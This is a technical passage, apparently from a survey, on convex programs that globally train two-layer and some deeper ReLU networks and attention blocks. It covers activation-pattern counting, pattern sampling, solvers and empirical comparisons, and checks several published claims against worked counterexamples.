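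Merging works because, under weight decay, a merged neuron's penalty is never larger than the total penalty of the two neurons it replaces. Other penalties can lack this property. Suppose we fix all output weights at 1 or −1 and penalize each neuron by (β/2)‖w‖². Two copies of w then have a total penalty of β‖w‖², but the merged neuron 2w has twice that. Splitting a neuron into k equal parts divides its penalty by k, so the best network uses every available neuron, and no finite width is enough.

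*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* has to allow repeats in its list of patterns, because merging two neurons with the same pattern may increase its penalty. The penalty is meant to limit the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all pairs of inputs. A small L means that slight changes to an input cannot alter the output much. Computing L is NP-hard, so the method instead penalizes a number ρ that satisfies a certain matrix inequality, which guarantees that √ρ is at least L. Merging the neurons preserves the outputs on the training examples, but it can change them on inputs where only one of the two neurons was active, and L depends on those inputs too.

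The result is also weaker than Pilanci and Ergen's theorem. The method fixes the output weights, the patterns and some auxiliary variables in the matrix inequality, which leaves a convex problem in ρ and the input weights. This problem is a convex restriction, meaning that it covers only part of the original set of networks. If the method starts from a trained network, its solution is at least as good as that network but may not be the global optimum. The usual program allows two neurons for every pattern, so building it from the patterns of a trained network can double the width. Keeping separate lists of patterns for positive and negative output weights avoids this, which makes the comparison fair.

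### Zero weight decay and AdamW

The duality argument needs a positive β, but at β = 0 the two optimal values still agree for a wide enough network, since merging neurons does not change the objective when there is no penalty. However, the objective no longer selects features. If we add the same vector from K_i to both v_i and u_i, the predictions do not change, and at β = 0 neither does the objective. In the example with two data points, v_1 = 1 + c and u_1 = c are optimal for every c ≥ 0, so an optimal network can contain neurons of any size that cancel each other out.

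Pilanci and Ergen show that as β tends to zero, the optimal networks approach the exact fit with the smallest total Σ|α_j|, where the input weights have length one. In the example, that fit has only two neurons, (1, 1) and (−√2, √2). Mishkin and Pilanci point out that the optimal solutions for positive β stay within a fixed bound, so most of the solutions at β = 0 are not limits of these solutions.

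Many engineers train with AdamW, an optimizer whose "weight decay" is not a penalty in the training objective. For plain gradient descent the distinction is harmless, because shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step has the same effect as adding a squared penalty to the loss. Adam, however, divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its size, and AdamW applies the shrinkage after this division. Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to a single weight θ, λ the strength of the decay and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If training comes to rest with a steady gradient, then

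g / (|g| + ε) = −λθ

whereas a squared penalty would give g = −βθ. Under AdamW, either g is almost zero or |θ| is almost 1/λ. These are the conditions for a stationary point of the loss when every weight must lie between −1/λ and 1/λ.

The convex program does not fit this problem. Two neurons can each stay within the weight limits while their sum exceeds them, which rules out merging. Weights within the limits also incur no penalty, so the problem does not favor removing redundant neurons. With small random batches, the gradient never settles completely, and the calculation is only a guide. Still, the calculation gives no reason to expect a network trained with AdamW to have the sparse features that the theorem describes.

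### Other losses

The merging proof depends only on the predictions, not on the loss, so any loss that is convex in the predictions gives a convex program with the same penalty and the same cones. Pilanci and Ergen derive the corresponding dual, which has the same constraints but a different objective, and ν is no longer the residual. For a smooth loss, each entry of ν is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to that example's prediction. With the logistic loss and labels of 1 and −1, an example that the network classifies correctly by a wide margin has an entry close to zero.

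Mishkin and Pilanci show that all optimal networks still make the same predictions on the training data if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that its graph contains no straight segments. The hinge loss is convex but not strictly convex. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. A prediction s between 0 and 1 then has a hinge loss of 1 − s, and the smallest weight decay penalty for a network that makes this prediction is βs. At β = 1 the total is 1 for every s in that range, so optimal networks can make different predictions on this training example.

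### Several outputs

A classifier with ten classes usually has ten outputs, so each hidden neuron has a vector a_j of output weights instead of a single number. Pilanci and Ergen write that their results "immediately extend to vector outputs", but they do not give the derivation for ReLU networks, and two of the steps above fail when a_j is a vector.

Balancing still works and gives a penalty of β‖w_j‖‖a_j‖ per neuron, but two neurons with the same pattern can no longer generally be merged into one. Together they contribute D_i X (w aᵀ + w′ a′ᵀ), and the matrix in brackets is generally not the product of one input vector and one output vector, as it would be for a single neuron. The limit of two feature directions per cone therefore no longer holds.

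The dual has a related problem. The dual variable is now a matrix N with one column per output, and the constraint for each cone is

‖Nᵀ D_i X w‖ ≤ β‖w‖ for every w in K_i

With one output, checking this meant maximizing a linear function over a cone, which is a convex problem, but with several outputs it means maximizing a length, which is not. We can still write a convex program with one matrix of coefficients per pattern, but its penalty is the smallest total size of neurons in the cone that add up to that matrix, which may be hard to compute. Zeger and Pilanci mention work by Prakhya and colleagues that replaces the problem with semidefinite relaxations, which are easier convex problems that give lower bounds.

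Weight decay also encourages outputs to share features. A neuron with ‖w‖ = 1 that feeds two outputs with weight 1 each adds √2β to the penalty, while two separate copies of that neuron, each feeding one output, add 2β in total.

### A fixed training set

Because the activation patterns depend on the training inputs, a new input can split some of the cones. For example, if the point (0, 1) is added to the data set with (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0), its weighted sum for w = (a, b) is b. In the cone of the pattern (1,1,1), where a and a + b are both at least zero, b can have either sign, so the cone splits in two. The cone of (0,0,0) also splits, and the other two remain whole, which raises the number of patterns from four to six. An engineer therefore has to rebuild the program each time data is added.

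Zeger and Pilanci contrast this with an approach by Bienstock and colleagues, who round the data and weights to a limited number of bits. A single polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, then encodes the training problems for all data sets of a given size whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. Each data set corresponds to one face, and training on that data set means solving a linear program over its face. The method allows non-convex losses and doesn't require weight decay. But its answer is approximate, with an error that depends on the rounding, whereas Pilanci and Ergen's program is exact for the one data set that defines it.

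## How many activation patterns there are, and what solving or sampling them costs

The amount of computation needed to solve the convex program depends mainly on P, the number of activation patterns. When the data have low rank, a computer can list all the patterns. For most real data the list is far too long, so researchers instead solve the program for a random sample of patterns, often without the cone constraints.

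### Counting the patterns

Each training example x defines a hyperplane x·w = 0 through the origin, and together the n hyperplanes divide the space of weight vectors into the activation cones. Only the part of w in the span of the examples affects the weighted sums, so we can count the cones in r dimensions.

Let N(n, r) be the largest number of cones that n hyperplanes can produce in r dimensions. The last hyperplane is itself a space of r − 1 dimensions, and the other n − 1 hyperplanes cut it into at most N(n − 1, r − 1) pieces. Each piece splits one existing cone in two, so

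N(n, r) = N(n − 1, r) + N(n − 1, r − 1)

With the starting values N(1, r) = 2 and N(n, 1) = 2, this gives

P ≤ 2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of a. Kim and Pilanci trace the growth rate of P to a 1965 paper by Cover. The bound is exact when every set of r examples is linearly independent.

| Rank r | Bound on P for n = 100 | Bound on P for n = 1,000 |
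|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 9,902 | 999,002 |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 83 billion |
| 10 | 3.8 trillion | 5.3 × 10²¹ |

At rank 2 the bound is 2n. Each example marks two opposite points on the circle of directions, so n examples cut the circle into at most 2n arcs. The points (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0) have four patterns instead of six because the first two define the same line. If r = n, the bound is 2ⁿ and every string of zeros and ones occurs.

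The formula counts only cones that have an interior. A few more patterns can occur where some weighted sum is exactly zero, such as the pattern that belonged only to w = 0 in the example with two data points. The cones for these patterns are flat, and Mishkin and colleagues prove that each one lies inside a cone with an interior. The patterns of the two cones give the same outputs on the flat cone, so the program can leave the flat cones out.

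### Polynomial in n, exponential in the rank

Interior-point solvers, the standard general-purpose tools for constrained convex problems, do work that grows with the cube of the number of variables. The program has 2dP variables, and P grows roughly like r(n/r)^r. This leads to the solving time that Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, quote from Pilanci and Ergen:

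O(d³ r³ (n/r)^(3r))

Pilanci and Ergen call this polynomial time, and for a fixed rank it is polynomial in n. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the bound by 2⁶ = 64 at rank 2 and by 2³⁰, or about a billion, at rank 10. For n = 100 and d = r = 10, the bound is 10³⁶ operations, ignoring constant factors, which would take a machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second about 30 billion years. Bai and colleagues propose a solver that lowers the exponent from 3r to 2r, which reduces the count to 10²⁴ per iteration.

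The exact program is therefore practical only for data of very low rank. Convolutional networks partly avoid this limit because each filter takes only a few pixels as input. A 3 × 3 filter on a grey-scale image has nine inputs, so the rank is at most 9 however large the image is. Even at rank 9, the bound on solving time grows with the 27th power of the number of examples.

### Drawing patterns at random

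We can avoid listing every activation pattern by drawing a vector g of d independent standard normal numbers, recording which examples satisfy x·g ≥ 0, and repeating this many times. We then remove duplicates and the pattern with no active examples, and solve the convex program for the remaining patterns. The optimal value of this sampled program cannot be lower than that of the full one, because omitting a pattern is equivalent to setting its weight vectors to zero in the full program.

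A random normal vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance of drawing a pattern is the share of directions that fall in its cone. Zeger and Pilanci describe this share as the cone's solid angle. For the points (2,2), (3,3) and (1,0), the cones of (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) span 135 degrees each, and the other two span 45 degrees each. The chance is 3/8 for each wide cone and 1/8 for each narrow one, so twenty draws miss the pattern (1,1,0) about 7% of the time.

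Zeger and Pilanci report that on the order of P log P draws give the global optimum with high probability. That many draws are enough to see every pattern if all cones are equally wide, but more are needed if some are narrower. Drawing that many takes more work than listing the patterns, so sampling helps only if a small sample is good enough. According to Mishkin and colleagues, the sampled program has the same optimal value as the full one if the sample includes all the patterns used by any one optimal network. An optimal network needs at most n neurons, so n patterns would be enough, but we don't know in advance which ones.

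Some of the patterns that sampling misses are of little use. Suppose two examples point in directions one degree apart. A randomly drawn neuron activates on exactly one of them with probability 1/180. Such a neuron is almost perpendicular to both examples, so its output on the active one is at most about 1.7% of what it would be if the neuron pointed straight at that example. Using it to fit the difference between the two examples takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes.

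With many inputs, sampling can also miss patterns that matter. Suppose there are 30 perpendicular examples of length one, each with target 1, and β = 1. All 2³⁰ patterns are equally likely, with a probability of about one in a billion each. The optimal network has a single neuron that is active on every example, and a sample of a few thousand patterns will almost certainly miss that pattern. A network that uses a pattern with 15 active examples and its opposite can reach an objective of 6.75, compared with the optimum of 4.98. But it has two neurons that each point towards half of the examples, instead of one that points towards all of them. A sampled program can therefore get reasonably close to the best objective with features that no optimal network contains.

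Bai and colleagues give a guarantee for which the required number of sampled patterns grows only linearly with n and does not depend on the rank. For n = 100, about 4,160 patterns are enough to ensure, with probability at least 95%, that one more random pattern has at most a 5% chance of lowering the optimal value. The theorem makes no assumption about the data, but it bounds only the chance of an improvement, not its size. A sample that misses the one-in-a-billion pattern above can therefore meet this standard, however much that pattern would improve the objective. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly bound the gap to the full program. They argue that applying the theorem repeatedly shows the network to be nearly optimal, but the 5% chances add up, and the bound reaches 100% after twenty further draws.

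### Removing the cone constraints

The sampled program still has n inequalities for each weight vector. Mishkin and colleagues drop them and solve

minimize ½ ‖Σ_i D_i X u_i − y‖² + β Σ_i ‖u_i‖

with a single unrestricted vector u_i per pattern. This is an ordinary group lasso. It is also exactly equivalent to training a gated ReLU network with weight decay, with a fixed vector g_i setting the pattern of unit i.

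To get back to a ReLU network, Mishkin and colleagues write each u_i as a difference v_i − w_i of two vectors from the cone K_i. This is always possible if the cone has an interior, because for any point p in its interior and large enough t, tp + u_i also lies in the cone, and u_i = (tp + u_i) − tp. The two vectors give two ReLU neurons, one with a positive output weight and one with a negative, which together make the same training predictions as the gated unit.

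Without weight decay, the decomposition leaves the objective unchanged, so the gated and ReLU problems have the same optimal value. With weight decay, the penalty changes from β‖u_i‖ to β(‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖). For one-dimensional inputs, the penalty need not increase, since every number or its negative already lies in the cone. In higher dimensions, the increase depends on how narrow the cone is. Mishkin and colleagues give the example of two data points, (1, a) and (−1, a), with both active. For a = 0.1, the shortest decomposition of (2, 0) is (1, 10) − (−1, 10), which raises the total length from 2 to about 20. This factor grows without limit as a approaches 0.

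They also state that the factor is at most 2 whenever the rows of X are linearly independent. But in their own example, the rows (1, 0.1) and (−1, 0.1) are linearly independent and the factor is greater than 2. The proof does work if the rows are perpendicular. Their general bound allows the penalty to grow by a factor of 1 + 2κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of some subset of the rows.

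In 2022 they measured the increase on small data sets from the public University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, using 1,000 sampled patterns and β = 0.01. The table gives the size of the weights, with test accuracy in brackets, for the gated network, the ReLU network from the cheapest decomposition, and a ReLU network they trained directly with the cone constraints.

| Data set | Gated network | ReLU by decomposition | ReLU solved directly |
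|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 106 (68.4%) | 3,730 (68.4%) | 58 (66.7%) |
| oocytes | 114 (78.6%) | 11,900 (79.1%) | 85 (74.2%) |
| pima | 79 (73.2%) | 8,090 (73.2%) | 40 (75.8%) |
| wine | 19 (100%) | 197 (100%) | 18 (100%) |

Decomposition hardly changes the accuracy, so it is a reasonable way to get a classifier. But its weights are 10 to 200 times as large as those of the direct solution. Weight decay would not select such weights, so researchers cannot use decomposition to study the features of an optimal ReLU network.

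### A guarantee for random data

Kim and Pilanci use the same two steps to bound the gap that Bai and colleagues left open. They first show that the optimal value of the gated program with sampled patterns is within a constant factor of the optimal value with all patterns. They then bound how much decomposing the solution into cone vectors can increase the objective. Together, these bounds show that the optimal value of the sampled ReLU program is, with high probability, at most C√(log 2n) times that of the full program.

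The theorem assumes that the entries of X are independent standard normal numbers, that the ratio n/d is fixed and at least 1, and that d is large enough. The network must have at least

max{ m*, 320 (√(n/d) + 1)² log(n/δ) }

neurons, with half as many sampled patterns, where δ is a small failure probability. Zeger and Pilanci summarize the requirement as (n/d) log n patterns, which leaves out the critical width m*.

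Multiplying the constants from the two steps of the proof gives a factor of more than 6,000 for n = d = 300. A network with all weights at zero has an objective of ½‖y‖², so the guarantee is informative only when the optimum is less than 1/6,000 of that. The theorem is more useful for showing that, on data of this kind, the loss from sampling increases very slowly with n.

In practice, sampling does much better than the theory guarantees. In a 2024 experiment with n = 300 and d = 10, Kim and Pilanci found that about 30 neurons were enough to bring the objective close to its minimum, although their formula gives about 138,000 at δ = 0.01. Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024), in *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, report that training with a few thousand sampled patterns usually matches or beats the test accuracy of ordinary training, even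 on images.

Kim and Pilanci extend the bound to gradient descent from random starting weights, using the link between stationary points and sampled programs. They have to assume that training changes fewer than half of the initial patterns and that these changes are random. They checked this assumption on random data and on MNIST's handwritten digits.

### Solvers for the sampled program

For the gated program, Mishkin and colleagues use an accelerated proximal gradient method. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then replaces each block of coefficients z_i by

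max(0, 1 − ηβ/‖z_i‖) z_i

where η is the step size. Any block shorter than ηβ becomes exactly zero, so the solver switches patterns off as it goes. Reaching an objective within ε of the optimum takes on the order of 1/√ε iterations, compared with 1/ε² for a subgradient method. At ε = 0.0001 that is 100 against 100 million, before constant factors.

ReLU networks also need the cone constraints. The augmented Lagrangian method of Mishkin and colleagues replaces each inequality with a penalty for violating it, solves the resulting problem with the proximal method, increases the penalty where violations remain, and repeats. Bai and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps one copy of the weights for fitting the data and another for the regularization penalty and constraints, and gradually forces the two to agree. Each iteration on a sampled program takes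 on the order of n²d² operations.

All of these methods have convergence guarantees, but only for the patterns in the sample. Certifying that a network is the best for those patterns does not rule out a better network that needs a pattern outside the sample.

### Comparisons with SGD and Adam

In the largest comparison with ordinary training, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) used 73 UCI data sets with six strengths of weight decay each, for a total of 438 training problems. They ran stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam on the usual non-convex problem with seven step sizes and three random seeds, and kept the best run for each problem. For gated networks, their proximal method solved half of the problems about 100 times faster than SGD or Adam. For ReLU networks, the augmented Lagrangian method was also faster and solved 25% more problems than the best baseline. MOSEK, a commercial interior-point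 solver, often ran out of memory even with 32 GB.

Zeger and Pilanci reproduce this result as a test on 400 data sets with a relative accuracy of 10⁻³, but the main plot in the original paper uses a looser criterion. It counts a problem as solved if the objective is at most twice the lowest value that any method found. The proximal and augmented Lagrangian methods stayed ahead of SGD and Adam at stricter thresholds of 1.5 and 1.1 times the lowest value.

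The design favoured SGD and Adam by giving each 21 attempts per problem and counting only the best, but the choice of width worked against them. Mishkin and colleagues gave each non-convex network about as many neurons as the convex solution used. They argued that this could only favour the non-convex side, because its networks included every network the convex solver could reach. This makes the minimum at least as low, but it doesn't make it easier to find. Gradient methods do better with spare neurons, and Bai and colleagues cite a result that the training landscape has no spurious valleys once the width is at least 2n + 2. The convex solver for ReLU networks could choose from up to 5,000 sampled patterns. A fairer test would also have included much wider non-convex networks, which most engineers would train.

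In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Mishkin and colleagues generated 250 examples with 50 inputs from a random network of 100 neurons and tried to recover a perfect classifier. Of ten SGD runs, one diverged and four stopped at poor local minima, while every convex run classified all the training data correctly. But the convex program contained all the patterns that SGD had visited, plus 100 random ones. The experiment therefore shows that a convex solver can make better use of the patterns SGD visited than SGD did, but not that random sampling would have found them.

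The advantage in training does not carry over consistently to new data. On 20 UCI data sets, the convex ReLU network's median test accuracy was higher than Adam's on seven, lower on nine and equal on four. Its results were steadier, though. On one data set, Adam fell to 36.5% while the convex network reached 89.9%. With gated networks on images, the convex method scored 97.6% on MNIST against 98.0% for Adam, and 56.4% on CIFAR-10 against 54.3% for the best baseline.

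One of the two time series in Zeger and Pilanci's 2026 survey is an electrocardiogram with 2,393 observations, taken from an earlier paper. A network predicts each voltage from the previous three. The convex method reached a lower training loss than SGD and predicted the test signal better. The only other network in the comparison was trained with SGD, using a batch size of 100 and a grid of learning rates, so we don't know how Adam would have done. With three inputs there are at most 5.7 million activation patterns, so this is one of the few real data sets for which listing them all is conceivable.

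The second series comes from the New York Stock Exchange. The network predicts the logarithm of trading volume from the volume, Dow Jones return and volatility at each of the past five time steps, which makes 15 inputs. There are 4,276 training and 1,770 validation samples. The baselines include both Adam and SGD with momentum, each with five random initializations. Zeger and Pilanci report that the convex networks had the lowest validation error overall and varied less between runs. They show this only in a plot and don't give the baselines' widths or step sizes, so it's hard to judge how well they tuned the baselines. The bound on the number of patterns is about 10⁴⁰ here, so the convex program must have used a sample of the patterns.

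### Convex networks on top of frozen models

These solvers can't handle larger models, but a two-layer network can take a larger model's outputs as its inputs. In 2024, Kuelbs and colleagues retrained the last two layers of an 18-layer image classifier this way to make it more resistant to small malicious changes in the input. Their ReLU version replaces the cone constraints with penalty terms and uses standard optimizers such as Adam or SGD. The retrained models resisted these attacks much better than the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimization, a general method for finding flat minima.

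CRONOS, a 2024 solver by Feng and colleagues, applies ADMM to the sampled ReLU program on GPUs. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) uses CRONOS in COALA, a method that learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. A frozen language model supplies the inputs. CRONOS first trains a two-layer ReLU network on these inputs as a preference classifier, with squared loss and a sample of patterns. COALA then freezes the hidden layer too and adjusts only the output weights with a logistic loss.

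The first stage is convex because it uses Pilanci and Ergen's reformulation. The second is ordinary logistic regression on fixed features, so it would be convex whatever hidden layer came before it. The second stage changes the output weights from the values that were optimal in the first, so the finished network need not be optimal for either a single weight-decay objective or the sampled program.

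Feng and Pilanci justify sampling by citing Kim and Pilanci as having proved that the sampled problem differs negligibly from the full one. That overstates the theorem, which allows the two to differ by a large factor. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, which is not true of a language model's activations.

The COALA paper reports results competitive with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with as little as 17.6% of the computation. The experiments covered six models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single consumer graphics card, and included a blind evaluation with 107 people. However, DPO normally changes the language model's weights, while COALA trains a small network that scores answers, so part of the saving comes from solving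 a smaller problem. The convex guarantees apply only to this small network, whose activation patterns record which training inputs switch on each neuron. The features inside the language model stay as they were after pre-training.

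## Deeper networks and attention layers

The two-layer proof relies on each neuron's penalty, β‖w_j‖|α_j|, growing in proportion to its output. It also relies on each neuron having its own input weights, so we can add, remove or merge neurons without affecting the rest. Neither property holds in an ordinary network with a second hidden layer. Researchers have found convex programs for some deeper networks and for attention, but only after changing the architecture, the penalty or both.

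### Weight decay on a chain of weights

The simplest deep network is a chain of L numbers whose product s multiplies the input. For a given s, weight decay is smallest when all the numbers have the same size, and it then equals

(βL/2) |s|^(2/L)

With two layers this is β|s|. With three it is 1.5β|s|^(2/3), so doubling the output raises the penalty by only 59%.

This makes the dual's lower bound trivial. An admissible ν must satisfy |νs| ≤ 1.5β|s|^(2/3) for every s, but for large s the left side exceeds the right unless ν = 0. The best lower bound is therefore zero for any data, whereas the true minimum is about 0.145 for a single example x = 1 with target 1 and β = 0.1.

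*Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) studies networks that fit the data exactly with the smallest weights, which is the limit of very weak weight decay. Fixing the size of the early layers before taking the dual makes the dual bound nontrivial, but a duality gap remains when the network has several outputs.

### The gap in a small case

A three-layer network without ReLU is trained to map each of two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), to itself. It multiplies the data by three matrices, W_1, W_2 and W_3, whose product must be the identity matrix. Let ‖W‖ be the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Training minimizes the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_3, subject to ‖W_1‖ ≤ 1 and each column of W_2 having length at most one.

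In a standard network, both outputs depend on the same W_1. The best choice splits its budget equally, with 1/√2 on each diagonal entry. W_2 can be the identity, and W_3 then needs √2 on each diagonal entry to offset the scaling in W_1. The total is 2√2, or about 2.83.

The dual gives a lower bound of only 2. Taking the dual again shows that two separate subnetworks attain this value when each has its own first layer and its own budget. One uses its whole budget on the first input and the other on the second, so neither needs to amplify its signal in the last layer, and each adds 1 to the objective. The gap of 0.83 comes from sharing W_1. If we also optimize the size of W_1 and include it in the objective, the training optimum is 3 and the bound is 2.38.

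Wang, Ergen and Pilanci give both values in closed form, in terms of the singular values σ_i of the smallest matrix that fits the data. The singular values are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. With the early layers fixed at size one, the standard network's value is (Σ σ_i^(2/L))^(L/2) and the dual value is the nuclear norm, Σ σ_i. For c examples and c outputs arranged as above, these are c^(L/2) and c, or 100 and 10 for ten outputs and four layers.

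According to their theorem, the gap vanishes exactly when all the singular values are equal. But the example above is a counterexample, since both of its singular values are 1. The formulas agree only when at most one singular value is non-zero, as is always true for a network with a single output.

They leave the gap for standard ReLU networks open, except for three layers, one output and data of rank one, where they prove it is zero. In the example with two outputs, adding ReLUs does not close the gap. The two subnetworks have no negative weights, so ReLUs leave them unchanged and the dual value is still at most 2. In the standard network, the first layer turns the two examples into vectors with no negative entries, so they are at most 90 degrees apart. A linear neuron with a weight vector of length at most one can then produce any column that a second-layer ReLU neuron can, so the standard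 ReLU network cannot do better than 2.83 either.

A problem with a duality gap can still be solved. For deep linear networks, Wang, Ergen and Pilanci write down the optimal weights directly, even though the problem is non-convex. But when there is a gap, the dual bound no longer gives a certificate of optimality. In the example, the lower bound of 2 is too low to prove that a network with an objective value of 2.83 is optimal.

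### Parallel networks

A parallel network adds up the outputs of many separate subnetworks, as the second dual suggests. To close the duality gap, Wang, Ergen and Pilanci also change the penalty from the squares of the weight norms ‖W_l‖ to their L-th powers. The penalty on a chain with product s is then (βL/2)|s|, which is again proportional to its output. Each subnetwork behaves like a single large neuron, and the training problem has the same form as the one for the infinitely wide networks of Bengio and colleagues and of Bach, with subnetworks in place of neurons. By the same theorem of Carathéodory, cn + 1 subnetworks are enough for n examples and c outputs, and with that many the gap is zero for linear and ReLU networks of any depth.

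This proves that an equivalent convex problem exists, but it does not provide a practical way to solve it. Solving it requires finding the subnetworks whose outputs have the largest product with the dual variable, which Wang, Ergen and Pilanci acknowledge can be hard. This extends the search for the best new neuron to several layers of weights.

### The three-layer program

Ergen and Pilanci (2021) use a different penalty in *Path Regularization* to make the list of candidates finite. For each subnetwork, they multiply the squared weights along each path from input to output, add up the products and take the square root. For a single chain of weights whose product is s, the penalty is β|s| at any depth.

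Consider subnetworks with h neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Such a subnetwork outputs

± (s_1 (Xz_1)_+ + … + s_h (Xz_h)_+)_+

where each s_j is 1 or −1 and z_j is the input-weight vector of neuron j, multiplied by the sizes of the two later weights on its path. Its path penalty is β‖Z‖, where Z is the matrix with columns z_1, …, z_h.

A candidate is now a choice of first-layer patterns D_1, …, D_h, signs s_1, …, s_h and a second-layer pattern D′. Once these are fixed, both ReLUs drop out and the output is linear in Z:

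F(Z) = D′ (s_1 D_1 X z_1 + … + s_h D_h X z_h)

The convex program, with one pair of matrices Z_c and Z′_c for each candidate c, is

minimize ½ ‖Σ_c F_c(Z_c − Z′_c) − y‖² + β Σ_c (‖Z_c‖ + ‖Z′_c‖)

The columns of each matrix must lie in the activation cones of their first-layer patterns. The bracketed sum must be at least zero where D′ has a 1 and at most zero where it has a 0. Ergen and Pilanci derive the program by duality, but the merging proof also works, since we can merge two subnetworks with the same patterns and signs by adding their matrices.

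The data now appear in blocks D′D_jX, so each linear model applies only to examples that are active in both layers. For three examples with inputs 0, 1 and 2, a single neuron with a bias is active only on one side of a threshold, so it cannot be active on the middle example alone. With two layers, one first-layer neuron can output max(0, 2x − 1), which gives 0, 1, 3, and another can output max(0, 2x − 3), which gives 0, 0, 1. The first minus four times the second is 0, 1, −1, and the second-layer ReLU turns this into 0, 1, 0. The first neuron has the pattern (0,1,1) and the second layer has (1,1,0), so the linear model 2x − 1 applies to the middle example alone. The other neuron makes the second layer inactive on the third example but contributes nothing to the output on the training data.

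The penalty therefore selects whole subnetworks. It can set all of Z to zero but does not push individual columns to zero, so a selected subnetwork will usually keep all h of its first-layer neurons.

Giving each subnetwork q second-layer neurons adds nothing to the list. In Ergen and Pilanci's theorem, q changes the program only by replacing β with β/√q, because q identical copies of a neuron, each with 1/q of its output weight, produce the same output as the original with 1/√q of the path penalty. There is no benefit to having different neurons in a subnetwork's second layer, as long as there are enough subnetworks.

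*Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) gave an earlier program with a more serious limitation. The paper kept weight decay on the last two layers and fixed the size of the first. Its program requires each first-layer neuron, rather than only the sum, to agree with the second-layer pattern. Where D′ has a 1, a neuron with a negative sign must then contribute zero, because its contribution has to be both at most zero and at least zero. Neurons therefore cannot cancel one another, and the program reduces to the two-layer program with repeated patterns. In *Path Regularization*, Ergen and Pilanci acknowledge that these subnetworks are only as expressive as two-layer networks, and they attribute this to the single neuron in the second layer. But the path program has no such limit even with one second-layer neuron, so the limit comes from the constraints.

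### How fast the list grows

When the first-layer patterns and signs are fixed, the second layer's input is linear in the hd entries of Z, and the matrix that multiplies them has rank at most hr. The formula for counting cones therefore applies with hr in place of r. There are also up to (2P)^h ways to choose the first-layer patterns and signs.

With 100 examples of rank 3, a two-layer network has at most 9,902 patterns. Subnetworks with only two first-layer neurons have up to 392 million combinations of first-layer patterns and signs, each with up to 151 million second-layer patterns, for a total of up to about 6 × 10¹⁶ candidates.

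In general, the count grows like n^(2hr). Ergen and Pilanci derive this exponent but then report n^(hr). With more layers, the exponent grows with the product of the widths. If the first layer could be as wide as the data might require, the complexity would be doubly exponential in the rank, on the order of n^(r·n^r). The program stays polynomial in n only if the subnetworks are narrow.

For data of high rank, Ergen and Pilanci propose replacing X with its best approximation of rank r. For a loss whose slope is at most 1, the resulting objective exceeds the optimum by a factor of at most

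(1 + √(hq) σ_(r+1)/β)²

where σ_(r+1) is the largest singular value left out. They expect this factor to be close to one in practice. But their image experiments used h = 100, q = 1 and β = 0.001, and at those settings, guaranteeing a result within 21% of the optimum requires σ_(r+1) to be below 0.00001.

In a 2021 experiment on a toy problem with five examples and two inputs, the convex program could be solved exactly, and its optimum was 0.0007. Five runs of SGD on a network with five subnetworks ended between 0.0027 and 0.0239, while with 40 subnetworks all five runs ended at 0.0008 or 0.0009. Width made the non-convex problem easier, as it does with two layers.

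### Attention with a convex form

A transformer represents an input as a list of tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, each with a vector of d features. An attention head computes a score for every pair of tokens and uses the scores to mix the tokens' vectors. Let E be the matrix with one row per token. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality*, write a block with m heads as

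σ(E A_1 Eᵀ) E B_1 + … + σ(E A_m Eᵀ) E B_m

leaving out a constant factor. Here A_j determines the scores, B_j determines what each token contributes, and σ is an activation function, normally softmax.

A real attention head has four weight matrices. Its query and key matrices multiply to give A_j, and its value and output matrices multiply to give B_j. Sahiner and colleagues merge each pair and apply weight decay to the merged matrices, which changes the penalty. With a linear σ and weight decay on all four matrices, the penalty on a head whose output has size s would be 2β√s, the same concave penalty that makes the dual fail for a deep chain. With the two merged matrices, the penalty is β‖A_j‖‖B_j‖, as for a neuron.

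If σ is linear, the output depends on the weights only through products of an entry of A_j with an entry of B_j. Flattening A_j into a column and B_j into a row, multiplying them, and summing over the heads gives a matrix Z with d² rows and dc columns, where c is the number of outputs. The predictions are linear in Z, and the smallest weight decay penalty over all sets of heads that produce Z is β times the nuclear norm of Z. The training problem is therefore convex in Z once there are enough heads, and min(d², dc) heads are always enough.

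The linear attention block is not linear in its input. For one token with a single feature x, it outputs a constant times x³, while a two-layer linear network outputs a constant times x. If the constants are nonzero, the two outputs cannot match at both x = 1 and x = 2. This contradicts Sahiner and colleagues' statement that, without weight decay, the block is equivalent to a two-layer linear network.

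This program has no activation patterns and no finite list to choose from. The nuclear norm is the lasso penalty applied to singular values, so it sets many of them to zero and leaves a Z of low rank. The rank is the number of heads the block needs, but Z does not determine the individual heads. Suppose Z is the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. One pair of heads can produce it by supplying one entry each, with a total penalty of 2 + 1 = 3. Another pair can use the vectors (1, 0.71) and (−1, 0.71), one per head, as both A_j and B_j, with a total penalty of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Any rotation that mixes the heads leaves both the output and the penalty unchanged. The individual heads of an optimal linear attention block may therefore be arbitrary, even though Z is meaningful.

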